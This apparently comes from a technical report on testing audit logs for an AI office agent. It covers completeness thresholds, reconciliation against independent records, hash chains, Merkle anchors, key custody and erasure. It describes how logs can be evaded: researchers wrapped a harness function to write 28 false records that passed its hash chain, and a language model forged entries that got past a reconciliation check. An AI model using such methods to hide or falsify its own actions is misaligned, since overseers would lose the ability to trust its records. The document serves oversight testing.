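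Using one pooled threshold instead of separate ones can change the test result. At 0.1 per cent of 6,000 events, a pooled threshold would allow six misses. If all six were emails, the log would have lost 2 per cent of the agent's emails and still passed. Zhao reports the same effect in a tool that detects agents with excessive permissions. Its pooled score was 0.654 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the scores for the six data sources ranged from 0.411 to 0.961.

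With separate thresholds, the office agent's log may miss three file reads, one command, one web request and no emails, since one missing email out of 300 is already 0.33 per cent. Even if the log misses no emails in the test run, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), so the specification should state whether the threshold limits the misses observed in the test run or the miss rate in later use.

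Any tolerance for missing entries also changes what a developer can claim. Under Zhao's rule, one missing file read contradicts "every action is logged". If a log passes with one missing entry, the developer can say that it met a limit of 0.1 per cent in the test, but not that every action is logged.

Thresholds set after the results are known give almost no information. If two emails are missing, a rate of 0.67 per cent, the developer might argue that a 1 per cent threshold is reasonable for a first release, or that the two emails should not count because the mail tool was restarting. Either argument could have been acceptable before the test, so the specification should include exclusions as well as thresholds.

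Dai and colleagues followed this discipline even though it weakened their own study. They had registered in advance that human annotators must agree with at least 80 per cent of a sample of their model's verdicts on agent frameworks. The annotators agreed with 26 of 33, or 79 per cent, one short of the threshold. They kept the threshold and based no claim on the properties that the sample covered. They also recorded each change of procedure in a dated entry before the run it affected, which is a sensible rule for amending a log specification.

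### Linking tests to clauses and completing the specification

The last step is to link each test to the clause or promise it checks. If an employer uses the office agent to sort job applications, Article 12 of the AI Act may apply. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) breaks that article into numbered questions, including which events the system captures automatically, which it does not, and whether the log records calls to external AI components. The seeded events help answer the first two, and the sub-agent tests can cover part of the third. If a question has no test, the specification is incomplete.

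Clause 6.2 of the ISO/IEC draft covers timestamps, and clause 5.8 covers what happens when the log memory is full. The specification should name the edition, since the final standard may number its clauses differently. For an agent sold only for general office work, the specification may link only to the developer's published statement.

The completed claim for the office agent is that the log misses at most 0.1 per cent of the actions in each of the four classes during the test of release 1.0, including actions by scheduled jobs and sub-agents. An entry counts only if it contains every required field. All entries need the time, the run and call numbers, the user, the harness and model versions, the decision to allow the action, and its result. A separate claim about accuracy covers wrong values.

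| Action class | Seeded events | Additional fields | Independent record | Misses allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File reads | 3,000 | Path, hash of the content returned | Operating system's file-access record | 3 |
| Commands | 1,500 | Full command, exit code | Process monitor | 1 |
| Web requests | 1,200 | Address, method, hash of the data sent | Network proxy | 1 |
| Emails | 300 | All recipients, attachment hashes | Mail server | 0 |

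The claim is contradicted if any class exceeds its limit. It is supported if all four classes stay within their limits and the independent records cover the whole run. If the proxy stops recording for ten minutes and no class has exceeded its limit, the claim is undecidable, and the tester has to repeat the web requests. If an email is also missing, the claim is contradicted whatever the proxy would have recorded.

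## Testing whether every action is recorded correctly

To run the test in the office agent's specification, the tester triggers the 6,000 seeded events, collects the log and the independent records, and compares the two entry by entry.

### Seeding events and reconciling both ways

A tester can reliably match an event with its log entry only if both contain the same identifier. The harness numbers its runs and tool calls, but the operating system's file-access record has no field for those numbers. The tester can put an identifier in the event itself by giving each file a unique name, each web address a unique ending, each command a unique argument and each email a unique recipient, such as lawyer+0417@example.org. Without a shared identifier, the tester has to match entries by time and content, and cannot tell apart two reads of the same file within a second.

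After the run, the tester waits a fixed time for delayed entries to arrive, then exports the log through the auditor's own interface so that the test also catches export faults. The tester then performs a two-way reconciliation, searching the log for each action in the independent record to find missing entries, and searching the independent record for each log entry to find invented ones. Comparing totals is not enough. If the mail server and the log each list 300 emails, the log may still lack one that the agent sent and contain one that it never sent.

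| Tester's list | Independent record | Log | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Present | The entry exists, and the tester compares its fields |
| Present | Present | Absent | The log missed the event |
| Present | Absent | Absent | The event did not happen, perhaps because the model skipped it, and the tester repeats it |
| Absent | Present | Absent | The agent did something unrequested and the log missed it |
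| Either | Absent | Present | The entry is invented, or the independent record has a gap |

The tester should also check the comparison by deleting a few entries from a copy of the log and confirming that the comparison finds the gaps. Khatchadourian (2026), in *DFAH-Bench*, did this with 48 runs of two locally hosted models on small bookkeeping cases, deleting either the first tool call or all tool calls from copies of each record. A format check accepted every damaged copy, since an empty list is still valid. A check for the tools that each case required flagged only half of the damaged copies, because in the other half the tools were optional. Comparison with a second record, made as each tool finished, flagged every damaged copy and no undamaged record.

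Repeating the runs didn't reveal the missing call either. Each case ran three times, and the three records still agreed perfectly after the same call was deleted from all of them. A developer who reruns a test and gets identical logs therefore can't conclude that the logs are complete, only that any omission is the same in each. Khatchadourian's two records came from the same process, so comparing them would also have missed a fault that affected both.

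### The proof that an independent record is necessary

Zhao's proof that a log alone cannot show whether it is complete uses the word "world" for one possible history of a period, together with all the records from it, and makes these assumptions:

- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may sign them. It may omit an action but never records one that it did not take.
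- An independent writer, such as a mail gateway, accurately records what passes through it. The audited party cannot alter or forge those records.
- A decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

Suppose the records would be the same whether the claim is true or false. A rule that reads only those records must give the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" and "contradicted" would each be wrong in one case, so a sound rule has to return "undecidable".

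A rule that reads only the audited party's records can never return "supported" if it must not do so when the claim is false. In any world where the claim is true, a forbidden action could have occurred without the audited party recording it. The claim would then be false but the records would be the same, so the rule would have to give the same answer in both worlds, and that answer could not be "supported". Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints of the submitted entries do not help, because the omitted action changes none of them.

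Contradicting a claim takes much less evidence than supporting it, since one unapproved email is enough if the log of grants is complete. The proof also shows only that an independent record is necessary for support. That record is not sufficient if the agent can send email by a route that avoids the gateway.

Assuming that the audited party never invents log entries is generous, because faulty software does invent them. Without this assumption, the claim of completeness would still fail, because even more possible histories would fit the same records. An entry in the agent's own log would also no longer prove that the action happened.

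An independent record can also be inconclusive, as in Zhao's case of the fourth email, which left the agent's account but does not appear in the signed log. Zhao's verdict is "undecidable", although the authorisation server has no grant for the email, which suggests a violation. People share the account, so the gateway's record does not establish that the agent sent the message. If that record included an identifier of the sending program, it could resolve whether the agent did. In the office agent's test, nobody else uses the agent's mail account, so the tester would count the same finding as a miss.

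The list of seeded events is a record that the audited party did not write, but it does not cover other events. If the agent sends an email that nobody requested, the tester needs the mail server's record to notice it.

### Choosing where to keep the independent record

The best place for an independent record depends on the kind of error the tester wants to find.

| Place | What it shows | What it misses |
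|---|---|---|
| Between the harness and the model server | Every call the model requests, including calls that the harness refuses | A run's last tool result, if the harness never sends it back; a false result that reaches both model and log; actions the harness takes without consulting the model |
| Operating system | Processes, exit codes and file accesses | Refused calls; the text that a process printed; which tool call caused an action |
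| Gateway | The destination and content of each email or web request | Local actions; calls that the harness refused; traffic by another route |
| Model provider's stored copy | The same traffic with the model, beyond the operator's reach | The same gaps as other records of model traffic, and any calls the provider did not store |

To check the office agent's file reads, a tester can compare records from two of these places. The model traffic shows whether the model requested a read, and the operating system's record shows whether the read took place. If a requested read didn't take place, it was probably refused or failed, and the log should contain an entry for that too.

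Dai and colleagues measured the delay and storage that such records add. A proxy that copied the traffic between harness and model added a median of about 1.2 milliseconds to each call. The outside record needed 1.08 times as much storage as the log it checked, but their own version used 2.78 times as much because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step.

They also compared their copy of the traffic with the model provider's copy, which the test operator cannot change. All 708 calls in one set of runs matched byte for byte. For two harnesses that stream their model calls, the provider returned copies of only 192 of 268 calls and 234 of 316. A tester should therefore find out what the provider stores before relying on its copies.

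### Reconciliation on five real harnesses

*Hearsay* tested two-way reconciliation on five of the sixteen frameworks that Dai and colleagues had audited. Three are products for programmers (aider, cline and opencode) and two are research tools (SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent). Of the fourteen programming tasks, eight recreate failures from real production incidents and six come from SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of software faults. Each framework attempted each task twice, for at most seven minutes per attempt. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each drove 140 runs, and GPT-5.5 drove 84 runs on three of the frameworks.

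The researchers kept a ledger outside each harness. A proxy copied every request to the model and every reply, and a monitor recorded each process that started and each file that changed. The researchers split each harness's own record into units (a piece of the agent's text, the arguments of a tool call, or a tool's output), then checked whether each unit had a match in the ledger and whether each ledger entry had a match in the record. They exempted a short list of text that the harness legitimately writes itself.

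To measure detection, they copied records and altered each copy once, by removing a unit, changing one or adding one that never occurred. The comparison then had to be made from a single record, without the original.

| Records | Omissions found | Changes found | Inventions found | Total | Clean records flagged in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, five harnesses | 43 of 44 | 28 of 28 | 38 of 43 | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
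| GPT-5.5, three harnesses | 29 of 30 | 16 of 17 | 19 of 19 | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5, cline and opencode | 21 of 21 | 10 of 12 | 21 of 23 | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The single false alarm in the top row makes the comparison look more accurate than it was, because the researchers wrote some of the exemptions after reading those records. With only the exemptions they had named beforehand, the comparison flagged 37 of the 115 clean records. Most of these involved a run's last tool output, which the harness had never sent back to the model. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers fixed all rules and exemptions before any record existed, so the absence of false alarms there is much better evidence.

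The comparison would also produce no false alarms if it never flagged anything. To rule this out, the researchers checked 199 clean records against the ledger of a run on a different task, and the comparison flagged all 199.

They missed two of the 66 alterations. One of these changed a failed test to a pass in a run's last tool output, where the model traffic contained nothing to compare it with. In the later runs, their registered scoring script found only 3 of opencode's 8 omissions because it could not read the exported database properly. The table uses the figure they obtained after decoding the export. A tester could miss omissions in the same way with any log that stores messages in an unusual format.

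The method works only if the harness cannot write to the ledger and can reach the model only through the proxy. In the GPT-5.5 runs, network isolation enforced this, and the researchers recorded no outside connection. The study covered short programming tasks run by one operator and did not include emails. It supports using reconciliation to check the office agent's commands and file reads, but a tester would have to show separately that a mail server is an equally good source of independent records.

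### Scripted replies and live models

The ledger exposed a fault in SWE-agent that nobody had planted. In the 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the model sent 412 tool calls, and 37 of them (9 per cent), spread across 19 runs, were missing from the saved records. Of the missing calls, 21 came in replies with several calls, and 14 carried a "timeout" argument that GPT-5.5 added and SWE-agent does not accept. The researchers could not explain the other two. The automatic comparison, which used thresholds fixed in advance, flagged 15 of the 19 runs and missed the other four.

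The same harness code produced very different results with other models. Dai and colleagues found misleading SWE-agent records in 4 of 28 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 of 28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 15 of 28 with GPT-5.5. They found none in six runs with Claude Haiku 4.5, but that result is compatible with a true rate as high as 39 per cent. Replacing the model can therefore make a log less complete even if the logging software stays the same.

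A tester can replace the model with a script that returns prepared replies. The script can request three file reads in one reply, add an invalid argument, or repeat an email call, as often as the tester likes. The tester knows which log entries to expect and can rerun exactly the same sequence after a repair. This may be the only practical way to test a rare condition, since a live model might not produce it in a thousand runs.

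The tester also needs to prepare the tools. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system that records agent runs and can replay them with stored model replies. In the paper's own evaluation, ten replays ran without contacting a live model, but only two finished, because the system did not supply stored tool replies. For the office agent, the tester would need a test mail server and a fresh copy of the contracts folder for every run.

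A script contains only the conditions its author thought of. A tester who knew SWE-agent's documentation might have scripted several calls in one reply, but would have had little reason to invent a "timeout" argument. Live models produce such unexpected calls because they vary their actions even when the task stays the same. Khatchadourian ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of the same financial cases. On average, 94 to 95 per cent of the repeats gave the most common decision for their case, but only 45 to 52 per cent followed the most common sequence of tool calls and arguments, a share that cannot fall below 33 per cent with three repeats.

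Because of this variety, the tester also cannot list the expected entries in advance, so live runs depend entirely on the independent record. Scripted replies make sense for most of the 6,000 events, with added live runs that use the exact model version the developer will release. When a live run reveals a missing entry, the tester can add the condition that caused it to the script.

### How many events to test

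Suppose that every event has the same chance p of going missing, independently of the others. The chance that n events all leave an entry is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p at which a clean result would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the log misses none of the 6,000 events, the upper bound on its miss rate is 0.05 per cent. For the 300 emails alone, the bound is 1 per cent. The bounds are higher if the log misses as many events as the specification allows.

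| Action class | Seeded events | Upper bound with no misses | Misses allowed | Upper bound with that many misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File reads | 3,000 | 0.10% | 3 | 0.26% |
| Commands | 1,500 | 0.20% | 1 | 0.32% |
| Web requests | 1,200 | 0.25% | 1 | 0.39% |
| Emails | 300 | 1.0% | 0 | 1.0% |

Showing that a miss rate is below 0.1 per cent takes 2,995 events with no misses, or about 4,740 with one. Only the file-read test has enough events to show this, and only if the log misses none of them. The email test is weaker, since a log that loses one email in 200 would still pass it 22 per cent of the time. A developer who wants to promise that the log will miss fewer than 0.1 per cent of emails in later use would need to send ten times as many test emails.

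All these figures assume that every event has the same risk of going unrecorded, and SWE-agent shows that this assumption can be wrong. Suppose the office agent's harness has the same fault as SWE-agent, and the tester's script sends one valid call per reply. All 6,000 events leave an entry, so the tester reports a bound of 0.05 per cent. With a live model that behaves like GPT-5.5, the log could miss 9 per cent of calls, 180 times the reported bound. The bound applies only to replies with a single valid call, because the script tested no other kind.

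Events in the same run also share many conditions, so they are not fully independent. If the 6,000 events come from 100 runs and a fault affects whole runs, the tester has only 100 independent trials. If the tester finds no faults, the upper bound on the share of faulty runs is then 3 per cent.

The remedy is to list the conditions that could affect logging and test each one separately. Testers can find these conditions by reading the harness's code, especially the parts that handle refusals, retries, truncation and abandoned attempts, and by studying faults in other systems. Seyedkazemi Ardebili found that NovaFabric had recorded every expected model call and tool call, but only about 65 per cent of the evidence streams that the test scenarios declared, because it does not yet capture some categories of event. He also reports that faults he has since repaired had left three streams unrecorded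 without any error message. The table combines those faults with the ones Dai and colleagues observed.

| Condition | What happened to the record | How to cause it in the office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Several calls in one reply | SWE-agent saved neither the calls nor its refusal | Script a reply with three file reads |
| An argument the harness rejects | SWE-agent saved neither the call nor its refusal | Add an unknown argument to an email call |
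| A long tool result | cline kept only a shortened version | Read a very long contract |
| A summary of earlier messages | aider kept the model's summary only in memory | Continue a task past the model's length limit |
| A run that reaches its time limit | SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent lost their last texts or calls | Let the time run out during a web request |
| A streamed network response | NovaFabric discarded the event | Request a page that arrives in pieces |
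| Recording in a separate process | NovaFabric's recording component never reached that process | Start a sub-agent or a scheduled job |

A tester can check each condition separately without multiplying the number of events. If an entry always disappears under a certain condition, one test is enough to show it. If it disappears half the time, five tests would all miss it only 3 per cent of the time. With 300 emails spread over ten conditions, the tester has 30 for each, and if none of the 30 entries is missing, the upper bound on the loss rate for that condition is 9.5 per cent. That bound is loose, but 30 emails would be enough to expose a fault as frequent as SWE-agent's refusal of combined calls. The tester still needs thousands of events to find random losses, such as an occasional dropped message between the harness and the log store.

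The test report should list results for each condition separately, for the same reason the specification sets a separate threshold for each class.

### Wrong fields, duplicates, order and clocks

After matching a log entry to an event, the tester compares the entry's fields with the independent record. For an email, the tester checks every recipient, including blind copies, and the hash of each attachment. The values planted for the test should include some that software often mishandles, such as names in other alphabets, very long commands and quotation marks inside arguments. The specification has to define which differences are harmless, such as capital letters in an email domain.

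Some logs store the same content twice, and the copies can differ. In each of the two altered opencode records that Dai and colleagues missed, one word had been changed in a copy of a file that opencode keeps for display. Their rules checked only the text that opencode had sent to the model, which was intact. An auditor might well read the display copy, so the tester should check every copy that the auditor's interface can show.

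A harness can add false entries to a record by accident. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents that publishes the record of every run. In its airline customer-service test, the grading software replays the correct solution through the same program that the agent used, and that program adds the replayed actions to the agent's list. Liu found such actions in 68 per cent of 2,334 records. In 58 of those records, the agent had made no tool calls, but the record showed the complete correct sequence of actions. Some of the added actions were in the middle of a record, so cutting off the end would not have removed them.

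Software that tests logs can cause the same problem if it shares a component with the agent. A field naming the writer of each entry would let the tester distinguish the test software's entries from the agent's.

Liu found duplicate records on the same leaderboard. Its logging software recorded some model calls twice, once for an outer function and once for the inner function that contacted the provider, and the cost calculation added both. The reported usage was exactly double in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. One run's cost was listed as $149.98 instead of $74.99, and either figure is plausible. The leaderboard's maintainers reproduced the errors on their own archive. Liu discovered the errors only by recalculating the figures from more detailed records.

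A comparison that checks only whether each entry has a matching event can easily miss duplicates. Dai and colleagues gave a language model their rules and the ledger, and asked it to add false entries that would pass the comparison. All 35 attempts that repeated a genuine passage succeeded, while none of the 65 with new text did. The researchers then changed the rules so that each event in the ledger could match only one entry, with an exception for tool outputs that a harness legitimately stores twice. The revised comparison caught all 50 attempts in a new round but also flagged 2 of 21 clean cline records. For the office agent, identifiers make duplicates easier to detect, because two entries with the same run and call numbers are a duplicate, while two identical emails with different call numbers may both be real.

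The tester checks the order of entries by seeding actions in a known sequence, including several within the same second, and comparing the call numbers with that sequence. Actions that run at the same time have no single correct order, so the log should record when each one started and finished.

To detect clock errors, the tester needs a reference clock that the harness does not set. The tester compares each entry's time with that clock at the start and end of a long run, since an error can grow. The tester also sets the harness's clock wrong on purpose to see whether someone reading the log could tell. An error of a few seconds can lead an auditor to mistake a permitted action for a violation. In one of Zhao's invented cases, the authorisation server records a person's approval of an email at 10:02:11, and the agent's log shows the email being sent at 10:02:14. If the agent's clock were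 four seconds slow, its log would show the email being sent at 10:02:10, one second before the approval.

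## Testing whether changes to the log can be detected

Reconciliation shows whether the log was correct on the day the tester exported it. An employee or an intruder could still change an entry months later, before an auditor reads it. Developers guard against this with fingerprints that stop matching when somebody alters an entry. The tester checks these fingerprints by altering a copy of the log and running the verifier, the program that recomputes them.

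### Hashes, chains and keys

SHA-256, a hash function, turns data of any length into a string of 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that produce the same string. A hash stored beside a log entry reveals accidental changes, but someone who deliberately edits the entry can hide the change by computing a new hash and replacing the old one.

A hash chain links the entries. If rᵢ is an entry and hᵢ its fingerprint, then

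hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

where H is the hash function and h₀ is a fixed starting value. Suppose the office agent's log has four entries: two file reads (r₁ and r₂), a web request (r₃) and an email (r₄). If someone changes r₂, the stored h₂ no longer matches it. If they replace h₂ as well, h₃ fails, because it depends on h₂. To hide the change they must recompute h₂, h₃ and h₄, but H is public, so a short program can do this in moments. dos Santos (2026), in *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, therefore distinguishes a local adversary, who edits files, from a full-rewrite adversary, who recomputes the whole chain.

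A keyed hash, such as HMAC, mixes a secret key into each fingerprint. An intruder who can write to the log but lacks the key cannot compute a valid fingerprint for an altered entry. But the verifier needs the same key, so anyone who can check the log can also forge it. A digital signature avoids this because it uses a private key to sign each entry and a separate public key to verify it. Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, altered, forged or replayed 200 signed approval records in nine ways, and the verifier rejected all 1,800 attempts.

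Keys and signatures do not protect the end of the log from deletion. If someone removes r₄ and its fingerprint, the other three entries still form a valid chain. Deleting an entry breaks a keyed chain only if another entry follows it, although Fernandez writes that any deletion does. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) explains that a chain cut off at any point is still valid, so the verifier needs the latest fingerprint and the number of entries from a source outside the log. A receipt can serve the same purpose. In *Names Are Not Objects* (2026), a design for confining coding agents, the component that authorises an action returns the signed fingerprint of the log entry to the requester. Whoever keeps the receipt for r₄ can later show that the log once contained it.

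### Merkle trees and anchors

A Merkle tree combines fingerprints in pairs until only one is left, called the root. With lᵢ = H(rᵢ), the tree for the four entries is:

m₁₂ = H(l₁, l₂)
m₃₄ = H(l₃, l₄)
root = H(m₁₂, m₃₄)

An auditor who holds the root can check the web request without seeing the contracts or the email. The developer supplies r₃, l₄ and m₁₂. The auditor computes l₃, then m₃₄, then the root, and compares the result with the root they hold. The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, so doubling the log adds one hash. For 2²⁰ entries, about a million, the proof is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. With a plain chain, checking an early entry against the latest fingerprint would require every later entry.

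Someone who controls the log store can still change r₂ and compute a new root. An anchor makes this detectable because another party holds the old root, which does not match the new one. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) places the anchor outside the control of the agent's operator, since otherwise an auditor still has to trust the operator. *Traceable World State* (2026), a design for recording what robots do, notes that an attacker who can replace the log and every outside checkpoint can still compute a new, consistent chain. The log store's administrators should therefore have no access to the anchors.

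### Altering a copy of the log

The tester works on a copy so that the original remains available as evidence. The table uses the four-entry log, but in a real test the tester repeats the alterations at the beginning, middle and end of a long log.

| Test | Alteration | What the verifier should report | Layer needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | Replace the web address in r₃ | r₃ does not match its fingerprint | Hash chain |
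| Delete | Remove r₂ | A break between r₁ and r₃ | Hash chain |
| Reorder | Swap r₂ and r₃ | A break at the first swapped entry | Hash chain |
| Truncate | Remove r₄ and h₄ | Three entries, although the count held elsewhere is four | Latest fingerprint and count held elsewhere |
| Rebuild | Change r₂ and recompute h₂, h₃, h₄ and the root | A root that differs from the anchored one | Anchor, or a key that the attacker lacks |
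| Two versions | Give two readers different fourth entries, each with a valid chain | Two roots for the same period | Anchor that both readers consult |

The test should try changing every field, because a hash chain protects only the fields included in the hash. In the outside ledger that Dai and colleagues built, each row's hash covers the writer, sequence number, type, reference and content, but not the time, so someone could change the time and the chain would still be valid. The database blocks such updates for everyone except the operator, and the researchers describe the repair as trivial.

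An unaltered copy of the log should pass the check, even if it was exported a second time. Two exports can list the same fields in different orders, which changes the bytes and therefore the hash. *Agent Flight Recorder* and Fernandez both avoid this false alarm by fixing the field order and number format before hashing.

The tester should also try a log whose length is not a power of two. *Agent Flight Recorder* fills out the tree for such a log by duplicating the last fingerprint. With three entries, it duplicates l₃, so the log has the same root as a four-entry log that ends with r₃ twice. The chain and the sequence numbers would expose the extra entry, but a verifier that checked only the root would accept it.

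dos Santos lists similar tests for a penetration-testing harness, software that runs an agent to look for weaknesses in a system with its owner's permission. The list adds two substitutions, of the evidence behind an entry and of the token that authorised the action. It expects only the rebuilt chain to require an anchor, although truncation also needs something held outside the log. The tests that dos Santos ran covered altered, removed and reordered records, and the tool passed them. External anchoring existed only as a design, so dos Santos, who also developed the tool, rates its tamper-evidence as partial.

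### A tampering experiment on 10,000 events

*Agent Flight Recorder* tested each layer separately on an invented log of 10,000 agent events, making each kind of alteration at ten positions: the last two events and eight others spread through the log.

| Alteration | Chain alone | Chain and Merkle tree | Chain, tree and anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited event | 9 of 10 detected | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
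| Deleted event | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reordered events | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Divergent copy | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The verifier raised no false alarms. The chain alone missed both the editing and the deletion of the final event, because each event stores the fingerprint of the one before it and no stored fingerprint covers the last. The Merkle layer detected these changes because it saved a root for every batch of 100 events, and the saved root no longer matched after the final event changed.

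That result depended on two conditions. First, the log's length was a multiple of 100, so the last batch was complete and had a root. If the log had stopped at 10,050 events, no root would have covered the last 50. Second, the alterations did not change the saved roots, which an intruder in control of the log store could have recomputed. According to the paper, detecting truncation after a break-in requires a copy on another machine.

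To simulate divergent copies, the experimenters recorded one history with anchors and used a separate recorder for a different continuation. They then compared the second history's roots with the anchored ones. Every altered batch correctly produced a mismatch, but the experimenters already had both histories. In practice, a reader who has received only one version must know where to find the authoritative anchors and look them up.

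The tampering results come from one run on synthetic events. More runs would add little because the hash checks are deterministic. The experiment is good evidence that the software follows its design and that a plain hash chain leaves the last event exposed to undetected changes. It can't be used to estimate how often a real intruder would be caught, because that depends on which keys, copies and anchors the intruder can access.

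### False entries written as the agent runs

All these tests start from an entry that was true when the harness wrote it, so they would not detect the 28 false records that Dai and colleagues made aider write. All 28 passed its hash chain because the researchers had wrapped the one function that saves the model's reply, and the chain hashed a file that was already false. They repeated the experiment twice with the harness cut off from every outside connection except the proxy that logged its calls to the model. The results were the same across all 84 runs, and the ledger outside the harness exposed every false record.

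The invented text included a claim that the whole test suite had passed. When the researchers asked a language model what had happened in the first 14 runs that contained this text, the model quoted it as the agent's own report every time. A valid chain would not have indicated that the text was invented.

Zhao's proof that a log cannot establish its own completeness applies however strong the hash chain is. A better hash or more frequent anchors would not reveal an email that the harness never logged, because the hashes are computed only from logged entries.

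Tamper-evidence still makes later changes to a record detectable. This is useful because people usually have a reason to alter a log only after something has gone wrong, for example when a client complains about an email sent the week before. If another party receives an anchor every minute, staff who want to hide the email have at most a minute to alter its record undetected, probably before anyone knows that the email matters.

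An anchor can also rule out one explanation for a discrepancy. In Zhao's case, the signed log showed three emails and the gateway record showed four. Nobody outside the operator held a checkpoint, so someone could have deleted the fourth entry and rebuilt the chain. With an outside anchor made soon after that email, the auditor could have checked for a later deletion. If there was none, the auditor could have looked for a logging fault, a route that bypassed the log, or another user of the account.

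A harness like SWE-agent leaves out refused calls when it writes the record, and a hash chain would preserve that gap. The developer needs reconciliation to show that entries are right when the harness writes them, and tamper tests to show that nobody can change them unnoticed afterwards.

### Choosing how often to anchor

Someone who controls the log store and its keys can rewrite every entry made since the last anchor. The number of entries they can rewrite is at most the logging rate multiplied by the time between anchors. For example, a service that runs many office agents, writes 5,000 entries a second and anchors once an hour would leave up to 18 million entries open to rewriting.

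The fees in the table are derived from figures in *Agent Flight Recorder*, which measured the computing charge for 100 anchors on a test blockchain and converted it to dollars at assumed prices. The fees apply to a layer-2 network, which bundles transactions before settling them on the Ethereum blockchain.

| Anchoring interval | Entries exposed, at most | Anchors per day | Projected fee per day |
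|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 18,000,000 | 24 | $0.06 |
| 1 minute | 300,000 | 1,440 | $3.30 |
| 10 seconds | 50,000 | 8,640 | $19.83 |
| 1 second | 5,000 | 86,400 | $198 |

The fee depends on the number of anchors, not the number of entries, because each anchor contains one 32-byte root and a pointer to the previous anchor. At the assumed prices, anchoring directly on Ethereum would cost about 3,000 times as much as on a layer 2, or roughly $9,900 a day for one anchor a minute. Layer-2 fees are low enough that a busy service has little reason to anchor only once an hour to save money.

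Many developers will not need a blockchain. *Agent Flight Recorder* recommends one only for parties who have not agreed on anyone to trust, and describes a hash chain on write-once storage as sufficient for internal audits. Parties who have agreed on an auditor can use a timestamping authority, which signs a fingerprint together with the time, or a transparency log, a public list to which its operator can only add. The paper compares these options by argument, without testing them against each other. The office agent's developer could simply send each root to the outside assessor.

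A timestamp alone would not expose two versions of the log, because the operator could obtain timestamps for two roots and show each reader a different one. Readers therefore need to consult the same list of roots. Under the rules of *Agent Flight Recorder*, if the same recorder submits two roots for one batch, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct.

The tester should also hold back an anchor and check whether anyone outside the operator's team raises an alarm. An operator who can delay anchors without being noticed can extend the period in which the log can be rewritten beyond the announced interval.

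### Who holds the signing keys

BioFirewall, which screens plans for genome editing, shows how a signature can prove less than it appears to. Its released version signs its approval documents with a key created during installation and kept in the same process as the screening software. An intruder in that process could sign anything. Ali and colleagues point this out themselves and list what a real deployment needs:

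- a key outside the process, in a managed secret store or a hardware security module (a device that signs data without releasing the key);
- a separate signing service;
- a verifier that cannot sign;
- a documented procedure for replacing and revoking keys.

These requirements work equally well for the key that signs a log. To check them, the tester takes administrator rights on the office agent's machine and tries to read the key. The tester then asks the signing service to sign a replacement for an old entry. The service can sign it even when the key never leaves its device, unless the service keeps a count and refuses to sign the same entry number twice.

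After the developer replaces a key, old entries must still verify with the old public key. If the developer revokes a stolen key, the verifier must also distinguish genuine old entries from forged ones. Fernandez's design accepts approvals signed before the revocation and rejects later ones, but it does not claim to protect against stolen keys. A thief could backdate a forged entry, so the verifier should accept only entries covered by an anchor made before the theft, whatever date they carry.

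### Deleting personal data without breaking the chain

Data protection law can require a developer to erase personal data from a log. If the office agent's developer removes a whole entry because it contains a client's address, the chain breaks just as it would after a cover-up. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway for agents' tool calls that encrypts the sensitive content of each entry. To erase a person's data, the gateway clears the encrypted content but keeps the entry itself, so the chain stays intact. This works only if the fingerprint covers something that remains after the erasure, such as a hash of the content.

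*Agent Flight Recorder* instead makes the content unreadable by destroying its key. The system derives each event's key from a key for the whole batch, and each batch key from a master secret. Destroying only the event's key would leave the content recoverable, because the batch key can recreate the event's key. The paper therefore calls for destroying or replacing the batch key material. But the master secret can recreate the batch key, so the developer would also have to destroy that secret or change how the system derives its keys. Other events in the batch would become unreadable too unless the developer first encrypted them under new keys.

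The tester can plant an invented client's data, have it erased through the normal procedure, and try to recover it from backups and the remaining keys. The tester should also try to guess the erased data, because anyone with a list of likely addresses can hash them and look for a match with a hash left in the log. The verifier should report that the entry is intact but its content is gone, without calling this tampering. The erasure needs its own log entry giving the reason and the name of the person who ordered it, or staff could pass off a cover-up as a lawful deletion. The access tests cover who may order an erasure.

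Even if destroying keys successfully erases data, it may not satisfy the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. *Agent Flight Recorder* leaves the question open because the answer depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining details can still be linked to a person.

Routine deletion at the end of the retention period causes a simpler problem, since it removes the beginning of the chain. Before deleting the oldest entries, the developer should save and anchor the fingerprint of the last entry to be removed, so that the verifier can start from it. The tester should run one such deletion and confirm that the remaining log verifies, then remove one entry too many and confirm that verification fails.

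## Testing access to the logs and the record of permissions

A tamper test shows whether an auditor can detect a change to the log. An access test shows who could make that change and who can read the contracts and addresses in the log. The log also has to help an auditor determine whether the agent had permission to do what it did.

### Six roles and eight operations

Suppose the office agent's developer runs it as an online service for several firms. The ISO/IEC draft has separate headings for access by third parties, users and providers, but a test needs more specific roles because a provider's engineers and its security analysts do different work. The table shows an invented policy. Metadata means an entry's time, event type, run and call numbers, and result. Content means everything else, including an email's recipients.

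| Operation | Engineer | Security analyst | Customer administrator | Outside auditor | Regulator | Agent's own account | Details the access entry needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
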